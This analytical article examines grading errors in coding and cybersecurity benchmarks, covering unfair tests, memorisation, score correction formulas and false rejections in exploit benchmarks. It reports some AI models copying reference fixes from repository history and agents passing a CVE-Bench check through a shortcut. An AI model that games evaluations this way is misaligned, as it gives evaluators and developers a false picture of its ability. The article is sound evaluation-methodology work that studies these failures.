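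OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact reference patch for a Django login function, but the model put the patch's two lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another field name. On a site that identifies users by email address, this version could reject valid logins. The model had probably seen the fix, because its lines included a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. A model can therefore memorize the wording of a fix without being able to reproduce a working version, though a narrow test may require only the wording.

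Researchers outside OpenAI have also found evidence of exposure. Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025) cite research that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an openly available coding model. Those researchers searched for duplicates automatically and then had experts check the matches.

An audit can also miss unfair tests when a model remembers what they require. If o3 consistently passed a task because it remembered the required function name, the task wasn't among the 138, and OpenAI's engineers never reviewed it. The problem isn't visible in the benchmark score either. If two models are equally good at programming, but only one remembers what the tests require in 31 unfair tasks and the other fails all 31, their scores differ by 6.2 percentage points, which looks like a difference in skill.

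Aggarwal and Hu propose an experiment that could show whether models remember the unstated detail or infer it. Researchers would ask models to supply the detail from the issue text, once with the project's code and once without it. They would then compare models released at different times. If newer models could name `get_annotation` without seeing any of Pylint's code and older ones couldn't, memory would be the likely reason.

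### The July audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which also sells evaluation services to AI developers, maintains SWE-Bench Pro. The paper that introduced it, *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, with fixes that average 107 lines across four files. To limit contamination, the benchmark's creators bought access to 18 private codebases and took the rest from projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which they say restrict the use of the code in training commercial models. They also had a professional engineer review every task to clarify the description, remove ambiguous tests and confirm that the problem was solvable.

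OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. Two separate reviews then covered those 286.

In one review, AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them distinguish missing requirements from ones a programmer could infer. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In the other review, five software engineers assessed each task and found 249 (34.1%) broken.

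These percentages are shares of the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from February. They could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, or too high because the engineers saw only suspicious tasks and could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion.

Both reviews chose from the same 286 tasks, so at least 163 tasks (200 + 249 − 286), or 22% of the benchmark, must appear on both lists. OpenAI also reports a 74% overlap between the two reviews in the type of fault they found. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes this as agreement in 74% of cases, which makes it sound as though the reviewers disagreed about whether a quarter of the tasks were broken.

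OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- overly strict tests, which it had previously called narrow
- underspecified prompts, previously wide tests, which leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce
- misleading prompts, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests
- low-coverage tests, which can pass an incomplete fix

In one task with a misleading prompt, the model must convert entries in a book's table of contents to text. The prompt specifies the exact spacing, and its example begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

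Low-coverage tests can accept incorrect solutions, so the 30% isn't a rate of false rejection. The engineers marked low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1%, or about 30, in the agent review. If all of these are among the broken tasks, other faults affect about 180 tasks in the engineers' review and 170 in the agent review. This means that 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks could fail a correct response.

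### How a model can pass a broken task

According to OpenAI, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks and fails 144. Even if all 144 failures were on tasks that the agent review judged broken, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 such tasks.

| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
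| Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with low-coverage tests as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passed among the other broken tasks | 26 | 36 |

Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, but the last row shows that they can't explain all of them. The real numbers are probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task. For example, if it failed 5% of the 531 tasks outside the agent review's list, it passed 83 of the 200 broken ones.

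The same calculation works for SWE-bench Verified. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested* cites a score of 95% on that benchmark from the testing company Vals AI. If the company ran all 500 tasks, the model failed 25 and passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI called faulty. On the Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, the 30 best systems they studied averaged a 31% success rate, compared with 88% on the others.

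A model may also be able to copy the required details instead of remembering, guessing or inferring them. SWE-Bench Pro's computing environment included each project's full version history, including the original fix. The startup Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up this fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. About 18% of Opus 4.7's passes in that sample involved copying. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. A copied fix passes even the strictest test because it has exactly the names and messages the test requires.

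Evaluators can prevent this more easily than memorisation. Epoch AI, for instance, deletes any history that postdates the issue when it runs SWE-bench Verified. The 80.3% came from Anthropic's own scaffold, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so another set-up could produce a different score.

### Audits by other groups

Datacurve published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's. It drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, for a total of 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each attempt solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that the benchmark's graders rejected correct work 24% of the time, accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time, and gave the wrong verdict on about a third of all attempts.

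These figures are consistent only if the 24% and the 8.5% are both shares of all attempts, since they add up to the overall error rate of 32.5%. If they were shares of the correct and the wrong attempts, respectively, the overall rate would fall between them. If both are shares of all attempts, the graders rejected more than 24% of the correct ones. For example, if they passed half of all attempts, 65.5% of attempts were correct (50 − 8.5 + 24), and the graders rejected 37% of those.

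The 900 attempts are less informative than 900 independent attempts would be, because all 30 attempts at a task face the same tests and often pass or fail together. If they always did, the margin of error on the 24% would be about 15 percentage points in either direction. A language model gave the verdicts, without human reviewers.

Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro, because it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve commissions new tasks for DeepSWE instead of taking them from closed pull requests (AI Engineer, 2026). It reported a false-rejection rate of only 1.1% and a false-acceptance rate of only 0.3% for DeepSWE's graders. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building graders for AI agents, casts doubt on the second figure. It removed one block of changes from the reference patches and found that 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks still gave full marks. Models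 may rarely submit fixes with such gaps, so the 0.3% could still be right for real attempts. But lenient tests also reject fewer correct fixes, so leniency may explain some of DeepSWE's low false-rejection rate.

Individual programmers have also posted audits online. One checked 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks with Claude's help shortly after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, and considered it much worse than SWE-bench Verified, mainly because its tests were too lenient. Some tests, however, reject correct programs. The tests for one task, from a program called Flipt, come from a version with a bug, and they require the program to treat the statement that 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4 as false. Another programmer, who reports checking the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. These audits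 had less review than OpenAI's, but the upper estimate is close to the 23% to 25% from July.

| Audit of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent review | Broken tasks of any type | 27% of tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks of any type | 34% of tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Overly strict tests | 35% of tasks |
| Datacurve, reported by VentureBeat | Correct attempts that the grader rejected | 24% of attempts |

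Aggarwal and Hu's 35% seems high next to OpenAI's figures, given that it excludes lenient tests. But their definition of strictness is broad, and 143 of the 258 tasks they flagged scored a 3, the milder of the two failing scores. The 115 tasks that scored a 4 are 16% of the benchmark. Their judges also couldn't see the projects' code, while OpenAI's agents could look up conventions there.

Their 35% could still be an underestimate. The judges caught 78% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had already repaired for narrow tests, so the judges probably missed some others too. But Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks they knew were fair, so they couldn't measure how often the judges flag fair ones.

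### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited and had something to gain from the decline of SWE-Bench Pro. In an index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 when the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in mid-June. The 80.3% was Anthropic's result for Claude Fable 5.

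There are also reasons to think that OpenAI's findings weren't simply self-serving. OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, so the February audit exposed failures in its own review, and its main example of contamination was its own model, GPT-5.2. With the July audit, OpenAI retracted advice it had given five months earlier. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro by then, though its reason was that some models had copied the answers.

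Outsiders can't check most of OpenAI's verdicts from its two posts, which name only a few of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and describe just one from SWE-Bench Pro. This makes the results of Aggarwal and Hu, who work at Purdue University and published their code and data, important support. On their final validation tasks, Anthropic's model alone was as accurate as the two judges together, so their finding that strict tests are common doesn't depend on a model from OpenAI. They did, however, use some of OpenAI's 2024 ratings to check the judges. They also ran failed patches against loosened tests, and many passed.

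The audits give good reason to believe that both benchmarks contain many unfair tests, but the share depends heavily on how "unfair" is defined. OpenAI's broader claim, that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability, has less support. The audit doesn't show how much of the recent progress came from memory, and OpenAI confirmed recall in only a few published examples.

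Neither Scale AI nor the SWE-bench team appears to have published a detailed reply. In June 2026, four months after the first audit, the SWE-bench website still described SWE-bench Verified as a subset "for reliable evaluation" of models and said that reviewers had made sure the tests were correct. Scale AI's earlier account of its methods, the Scale Labs page *SWE-Bench Pro*, offers a partial defence. It criticises other benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues, which it says makes them too simple. Scale AI kept such issues and had engineers clarify them. This preserves more realistic tasks, but every added requirement has to match the hidden tests exactly, and in the table-of-contents task the prompt and the tests differ by a single space.

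## How false rejections change a benchmark score

The audits count unfair tests or rejected answers, but people who use a benchmark usually see only the score. They can estimate the model's true success rate from that score if they know how often the grader rejects correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones. But the estimate can be badly wrong if those error rates come from other models or other kinds of task.

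### The score formula and its correction

Let p be the share of responses that are correct, R the grader's recall and F its false-acceptance rate. Accepted correct responses make up R·p of all responses and accepted wrong ones F·(1 − p), so the score q is:

q = R·p + F·(1 − p)

Solving this equation for p gives:

p = (q − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks graded by a language model, but it works for any grader that either accepts or rejects a response.

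Suppose a model scores 60% on a math benchmark and the grader accepts 86% of correct answers, the average recall that Huang and colleagues found for one widely used grader. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, the model's true success rate is 0.60 / 0.86, or 69.8%. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.86 − 0.05), or 67.9%. The second estimate is lower because about 1.6 points of the score came from wrong answers.

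Adding 14 points to the score would give 74%, which is too high because the 14% is a share of only the correct answers.

Grading errors also shrink the measured difference between models. If the grader's recall (R) and false-acceptance rate (F) are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by R − F. With R at 86% and F at 5%, a 10-point lead becomes 8.1 points, but the better model still scores higher on average.

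### What the correction assumes

Evaluators estimate R and F by comparing the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of responses. Lee and colleagues show that the sample doesn't need the same share of correct responses as the benchmark. However, R and F must be the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to an AI classifier of peer-review comments, lists this assumption as a limitation.

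Recall often varies. For the grader in the example, it ranged from 78% to 92% across four collections of math problems. If the grader never accepted a wrong answer, a score of 60% would mean a true rate of 76.9% at the lowest recall and 65.2% at the highest. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case, a grader without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

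Even if R and F are constant, estimates of them from a small sample are uncertain. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance for the corrected rate:

[q(1 − q)/n + p²·R(1 − R)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·F(1 − F)/m₀] / (R − F)²

Here n is the number of responses on the benchmark, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses in the human-labelled sample. With 500 benchmark responses and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the 67.9% has a margin of error of about 8 points. If R and F were known exactly, the margin would be about 5 points.

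The correction becomes unstable when R and F are close. If they differ by 0.1, a one-point error in the score becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. If they are equal, the grader accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and the score contains no information about the true rate.

The correction can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often AI systems recommend products that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the error rate depended on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected estimates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check of AI customer-service agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the correction couldn't recover any of them. Similarly, a benchmark score of 0% stays at zero or below after correction,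 however low the grader's recall.

Finally, the error rates must be measured on the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* warns against combining a recall measured on types of defect with a score measured on turns of a conversation. For the same reason, evaluators can't use the share of tasks that OpenAI's reviews found faulty as a false-rejection rate in the formula.

### Random rejections and rejections tied to certain tasks

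A grader that rejects 14% of correct responses might do so at random, or it might reject every response to 14% of the tasks and accept every correct response to the rest. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, it scores 43% on a single attempt in both cases, but the scores differ when it gets several attempts.

| Result | True rate | Random rejections | Rejections tied to tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
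| Passes a single attempt | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Passes at least one of 5 attempts | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| Passes at least one of 20 attempts | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 86% |
| Passes all 5 attempts | 3.1% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

If rejections are random, each attempt has a 43% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.57⁵, or 94%. A correct response rejected on one attempt can pass on the next. If rejections are tied to tasks, the model can pass only on the 86% of tasks without them, so the overall chance is 0.86 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 83%, and more attempts can't raise it above 86%.

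The correction works in only one of these cases. Dividing 83% by the recall of 0.86 gives the true 97%, but dividing 94% by 0.86 gives 109%. To correct a score based on several attempts, an evaluator therefore has to know how the rejections are distributed as well as how many there are.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined this distribution for math graders. (GRPO is a training method that compares several answers to the same problem.) A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each of 24,998 problems eight times. The correlation between grading errors on answers to the same problem was 0.53, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the grader errs on all eight answers or none. Eight verdicts on the same problem therefore provide as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones, by a standard formula, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53).

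The correlation was about zero for answers with units, 0.09 for answers with trailing spaces, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. These differences make sense if a model adds a unit or a space on only some attempts, while the grader has trouble parsing a square root on every attempt.

Xin cautions that the correlation may partly reflect how difficult each problem is. A grader can falsely reject only correct answers, so false rejections cluster on the problems the model often solves, even if the grader rejects correct answers at random. This effect is limited, because a grader that rejected a random 14% of correct answers and made no other errors couldn't produce a correlation above 0.14.

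A bigger problem is that Xin doesn't clearly explain what counts as an error. Human labels cover only 5,556 of the nearly 200,000 answers, and Xin writes that the correlation doesn't use them. If some of the "errors" were wrong answers that the grader rightly rejected, the 0.53 correlation would partly measure whether the model could solve each problem. It is plausible that errors cluster, but the size of the correlation is uncertain.

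Clustering is easier to explain in coding benchmarks because every attempt at a task faces the same tests. But few tasks are completely impossible, since a model may choose the name the tests require, such as `get_annotation`, on one of its attempts.

### The ceiling on SWE-bench Verified

Tasks that reject every response lower the highest possible score. OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If no response could pass those 82, a perfect model would pass 418 tasks, or 83.6%. The best score when the audit appeared was 80.9%, so the leading model would have had less than 3 points left to gain, rather than 19.

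OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, but its o3 model had consistently solved them, so those tasks can't lower this ceiling. If only the 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests were impossible, the ceiling would be slightly higher, at 85%.

Scores have since passed both figures. The benchmark-tracking site Codesota, on its page *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists a score of 93.9% for that model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The site ranks it first of 81 models, although Vals AI reported a higher score, 95%, for Claude Fable 5. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that the figures for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic and that nobody had independently verified them.

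A model that scores 93.9% must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. The 83.6% ceiling applies only if the tests reject every correct response to those tasks (a recall of zero), so it doesn't hold for this model. If the tests accept a share r of the model's correct responses to the faulty tasks, the ceiling is 83.6% plus r × 16.4%. A score of 93.9% requires r to be at least 63%, assuming the tests accept no wrong responses.

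This doesn't mean that the tests are fair, because the model could have guessed or remembered what they require.

According to *Section 6*, a page of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic filtered out tasks whose solutions appeared memorised. The models' pass rates stayed about the same however strict the filter was, and Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the other models. This is evidence against wholesale copying as the reason for its lead. But a model needs to remember only one function name to pass some narrow tests, and the filter might miss this if the rest of the fix is original.

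OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro imply ceilings of about 75% and 77%, if tasks whose only flaw is lenient tests don't count as broken. The best score that OpenAI reports, 80.3%, is also above both.

### How unequal recall reverses a ranking

Unfair tests will accept a larger share of correct answers from models that have memorized what the tests require than from models that haven't. This share can also differ between models because of formatting, as it did for DeepSeek's models on Hugging Face's leaderboard. If the difference is large enough, the weaker model will get the higher score.

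| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 75% |
| Grader's recall | 85% | 95% |
| Score | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| Corrected with an average recall of 90% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Corrected with the model's own recall | 80% | 75% |

Model A's true success rate is 5 points higher than Model B's, but its score is about 3 points lower. With no false acceptances, the ranking reverses whenever the ratio of Model B's recall to Model A's is greater than the ratio of Model A's true success rate to Model B's. Here, a recall of 91% for Model B would be enough. Correcting both scores with the same average recall leaves the ranking wrong and slightly widens the gap.

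This also happens with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but when another language model, Mistral Large, graded the answers, Gemma's score was 12.7 points lower.

Correcting both scores with shared error rates made the result worse and put Gemma 33 points behind. The difference R − F was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so no shared value could be right for both. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed this bias, but the interval was too wide to use, running from Gemma 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

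Another method, PPI++, correctly put Gemma ahead. It starts with the accuracy people measured on a sample of each model's answers and uses the grader's verdicts only to adjust that figure. It still put Gemma's lead too high, at about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends measuring R − F separately for each model before using shared error rates, but passing this check doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On the math questions, the two models' R − F values were statistically compatible and their true accuracies were almost equal, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, depending on the grader.

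Rule-based math graders should be more stable than this because they rarely accept wrong answers, so R − F is close to their recall. But they can still reverse a ranking, since the reversal in the example with Models A and B involves no false acceptances.

### When wrong answers raise the score

False rejections lower a score and false acceptances raise it, so the score is too high whenever the grader wrongly accepts more responses than it wrongly rejects. This happens when p is less than F / (F + 1 − R).

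The table compares the grader from the first example with a looser one that Lee and colleagues use as an illustration.

| True success rate | Score with R = 86%, F = 5% | Score with R = 90%, F = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.1% | 36% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 60% |
| 75% | 65.8% | 75% |
| 90% | 77.9% | 84% |

The stricter grader overstates the success rate only of models whose true rate is below 26%, while the looser one does so for all models below 75%. Both overstate weak models' success rates and understate strong models', because weaker models produce more wrong answers that the grader can accept and fewer correct answers that it can reject.

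Coding tests can accept many incorrect solutions. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They first added tests for code that the original tests didn't run. They then generated faulty fixes that still passed and wrote more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

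In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program. The original tests use only text passwords, and 25 accepted patches fail if the password is a number, because they don't convert it to text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test is fair only if a competent developer should have anticipated them.

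The stronger tests also introduced false rejections. Yu and colleagues inspected them and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests too specific to the original fix. They repaired those tests before reporting the 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks instead leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. The 10.6% false-negative rate they report is the share of tasks affected, so it doesn't show how many correct patches the tests rejected.

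The 19.8% is a share of accepted patches, not of wrong ones, so it isn't a false-acceptance rate either. The 30 systems made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If those failures and the 2,184 patches were all wrong, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or 36%. If some of the failures were correct, there were fewer wrong patches and the rate was higher.

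The systems' average score was 73.6%, and removing the 2,184 patches lowers it to 59.0%. The errors would cancel out, making the original average right, only if another 2,184 patches were correct but rejected, which is 55% of all the failures.

There could be that many false rejections. The 30 systems that Aggarwal and Hu studied had a similar average score, and about 2,400 of their failures were on the 117 tasks flagged as too strict. The average score would be 1 or 2 points too low if all those failures were correct fixes, and 6 or 7 points too high if half were. Both estimates assume that Yu and colleagues were right about all 2,184 patches and that no other tasks rejected correct fixes. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether SWE-bench Verified scores these systems too low or too high on average.

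### What decides the direction of the error

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, mainly graders used to train models. They conclude that answer-matching graders mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Language models acting as judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a rule-based grader and a language model judged the same 500 math answers. The rule-based grader's errors made the score 10.4 points too low, while the language model's errors made it 17.4 points too high, so the two scores differed by almost 28 points.

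The survey also reports exceptions to the general pattern. In one study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair a benchmark were defective and rejected even the reference patch. A model trained to score math answers accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore attribute a grader's tendency to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones to what it checks and who built it, rather than to its type.

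The conclusion about test suites needs some caution because many studies look for only one kind of error. Yu and colleagues re-examined only patches that had passed, so they couldn't find correct patches that the original tests had rejected. OpenAI's February audit had the opposite bias because it covered only tasks that a model often failed.

Some programs that appear to have been falsely accepted are correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, in which extended tests rejected programs that the original tests had accepted. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

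Strict rule-based graders for math benchmarks have a false acceptance rate close to zero, so scores will usually be too low. For coding benchmarks, whether scores are too high or too low depends on the tests and on how good the model is. If both error rates stayed the same as models improved, false rejections would eventually outnumber false acceptances, because there would be fewer wrong responses to accept. But a weak model's score on the same benchmark could be too high, so evaluators can't treat a low score as a lower bound on ability without measuring both kinds of error.

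## Exploit-development scores and claims that a model lacks the ability

In cybersecurity, a false rejection can make a dangerous model look safe, because developers sometimes cite low benchmark scores as a reason to release a model. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, says that the makers of Claude, Kimi and GLM all report results on it. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use, and an exploit is an input or program that uses it.

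### What counts as success

In a capture-the-flag task, evaluators hide a random string (the flag) in a system, and the agent passes if it returns the string. Cybench has 40 such tasks, and *ExploitGym* (2026) uses the same test for 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. The test accepts any route to the flag, so it should reject few complete solutions. But an agent that gets past every defence except the last scores zero, the same as one that never found the vulnerability.

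*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) shows how much a pass/fail score can miss. It tests models on 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, and gives credit for 16 steps, from running the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but none completed the last step in the main experiment, so a test of that step alone would have given all eight a score of zero. GPT-5.5 did complete it on one bug when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which wasn't public, completed it on 18 bugs.

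Other benchmarks check whether an attack has put a server into one of several listed states. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) gave agents eight possible goals, such as changing the database or logging in as the administrator, for attacks on 40 web applications with critical vulnerabilities. File deletion was left off the list because deleting important files often takes the site down, which was already one of the goals. An agent that deleted files without taking the site down would therefore get no credit.

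That rejection is fair to the agent, because the instructions list the eight goals. Similarly, a model that stops one step short of a flag hasn't completed the task. But a safety argument depends on what the model can do, and a fair rejection can make the model look less capable than it is, just as a false one can.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive work, takes the opposite view. It calls offensive success "self-certifying" because a captured flag or a working exploit is itself proof. This is largely true when an agent passes, but a fail shows only that the agent didn't produce the particular proof the grader checks for.

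### How CyberGym scores an input that crashes both versions

Each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks gives the agent a short description of a memory error in an open-source program and the program's code from before the fix. The agent has to write an input that triggers the error. The grader runs the input on the program before and after the fix, using a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program and reports an error when the program misuses memory. The input passes only if it causes a sanitizer crash before the fix but not after.

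An input that crashes both versions therefore fails. Wang and colleagues found 759 such inputs across 60 projects and wrote that these trigger a different flaw from the one in the task. When they examined the inputs, they found this was not always true.

They first ran all 759 on the latest version of each program. Of these, 35 still caused crashes, which came from nine previously unknown vulnerabilities that had existed for an average of at least 969 days. The agents had found real flaws, but the task required a specific one, so failing them was correct.

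The researchers also compared the crash reports with those from the reference inputs and inspected the closest matches by hand. In 18 cases the official fix was incomplete, and the agent's input still triggered the original vulnerability. These were false rejections, because the agents had done exactly what the task asked. Wang and colleagues then replaced the fixed version in each case with one that removed the vulnerability completely. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different counts, with ten unknown vulnerabilities and 17 incomplete fixes.)

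There may be many more such cases, because the search depended on similar crash reports. The same defect can cause very different crashes, as Ding and Wu (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. They audited all 1,507 tasks with a language model, and human experts settled the tasks on which its two readings disagreed. They concluded that the fixed version still contains a flaw that fits the description in 205 tasks (13.6%). The fix was incomplete in 178 of these, and the description was broad enough to cover a second flaw in the other 27. An agent could follow the instructions in any of these tasks and still fail, although a different input might pass. The audit relied mainly on reading code, so it identified tasks at risk of false rejections rather than confirmed cases.

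Ding and Wu also examined a complete run by GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Its final inputs crashed the vulnerable version in 1,435 tasks. Of these, 1,286 passed, for a score of 85.3%. The other 149 failed because the fixed version also ended with an error. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of the passes had triggered the wrong flaw, and they couldn't tell for another 10.

If those verdicts are right, the model triggered the intended flaw in between 78.8% and 89.3% of tasks. The lower figure applies if all 149 rejections were correct and none of the 10 uncertain passes was valid, and the upper figure applies if the opposite is true in both cases. The reported score could therefore be too high or too low.

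The agent may not have been at fault in some of the 89 passes. In 110 of the benchmark's tasks, the description and the patch both indicate a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. An agent that triggers the flaw in the description has followed its instructions, but Ding and Wu would count that as the wrong target. They found no such inconsistency in the tasks for 39 of the 89 passes, so those 39 are the clearest false acceptances.

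### A measured false-rejection rate

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, measured how often a similar rule rejects valid results. Their benchmark has 344 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine). They ran each submitted input on the vulnerable version, the fixed version and the latest version, and a language model judged the results. The researchers then inspected every input that the judge had accepted, and every rejected input that had crashed the vulnerable version.

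Six models together produced 464 valid solutions. The grading rule rejected 204 of these (44%) because it requires a crash before the fix and a clean exit afterward. The table totals the paper's results for the three programs.

| Model | Valid solutions | Valid solutions the rule rejected | Score under the rule | Score after manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 99 (49%) | 32.0% | 58.4% |
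| GPT-5.4 | 134 | 61 (46%) | 23.3% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 40 (38%) | 22.1% | 30.8% |
| GLM-5 | 13 | 1 (8%) | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 3 (38%) | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 0 (0%) | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The rule lowered the strongest model's score by 26 percentage points and barely lowered the scores of the weakest. It also reversed the ranking of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on V8. GPT-5.4 had 36 valid solutions and Opus 4.6 had 23, but under the rule they scored 16 and 17.

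The rule rejected valid solutions when the fixed program stopped with a harmless error code, when the test machine failed, or when the fixed program still crashed because of the same flaw or a closely related one. In one Linux task, the agent's input caused the expected memory error in the vulnerable version, and the latest version handled it safely, but the rule rejected the solution because the fixed version still crashed on a related bug.

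The 44% rate may not apply to CyberGym. CyberGym's published rule requires only that the fixed program has no sanitizer crash, so a harmless error code should be acceptable. But the GLM-5.3 run was stricter and counted any result other than a normal exit or a timeout as a crash. CyberGym's programs also differ, and most are smaller than a browser engine or an operating system kernel. Another reason for caution is that Lee and colleagues were promoting their own judge as a replacement for the rule, and they decided which solutions were valid.

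Security researchers often guard more carefully against false acceptances than against false rejections. For *CrossPloit* (2026), a benchmark about adapting exploits to other versions of a program, two people independently checked which versions were exploitable. The paper describes false acceptances as unlikely but acknowledges that false rejections weren't controlled in the same way. The checkers could miss an exploitable version if both ran out of time or if the old software wouldn't build.

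### Loose checks and shortcuts

Cybersecurity scores can also be too high. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) reports two faulty checks in CVE-Bench. One passed an agent if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database had never executed it. This inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. The other was meant to detect whether an agent had made the web server contact a forbidden address, but agents could pass by contacting the address themselves. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers fixed this check.

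The best result in the original CVE-Bench paper was 13%, so the 32.5-point inflation must have been measured on other runs.

Later versions of CVE-Bench include these corrections, but old scores are still cited. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, taken from OpenAI's system card for the model. That score is for version 1.0, which doesn't have the corrections.

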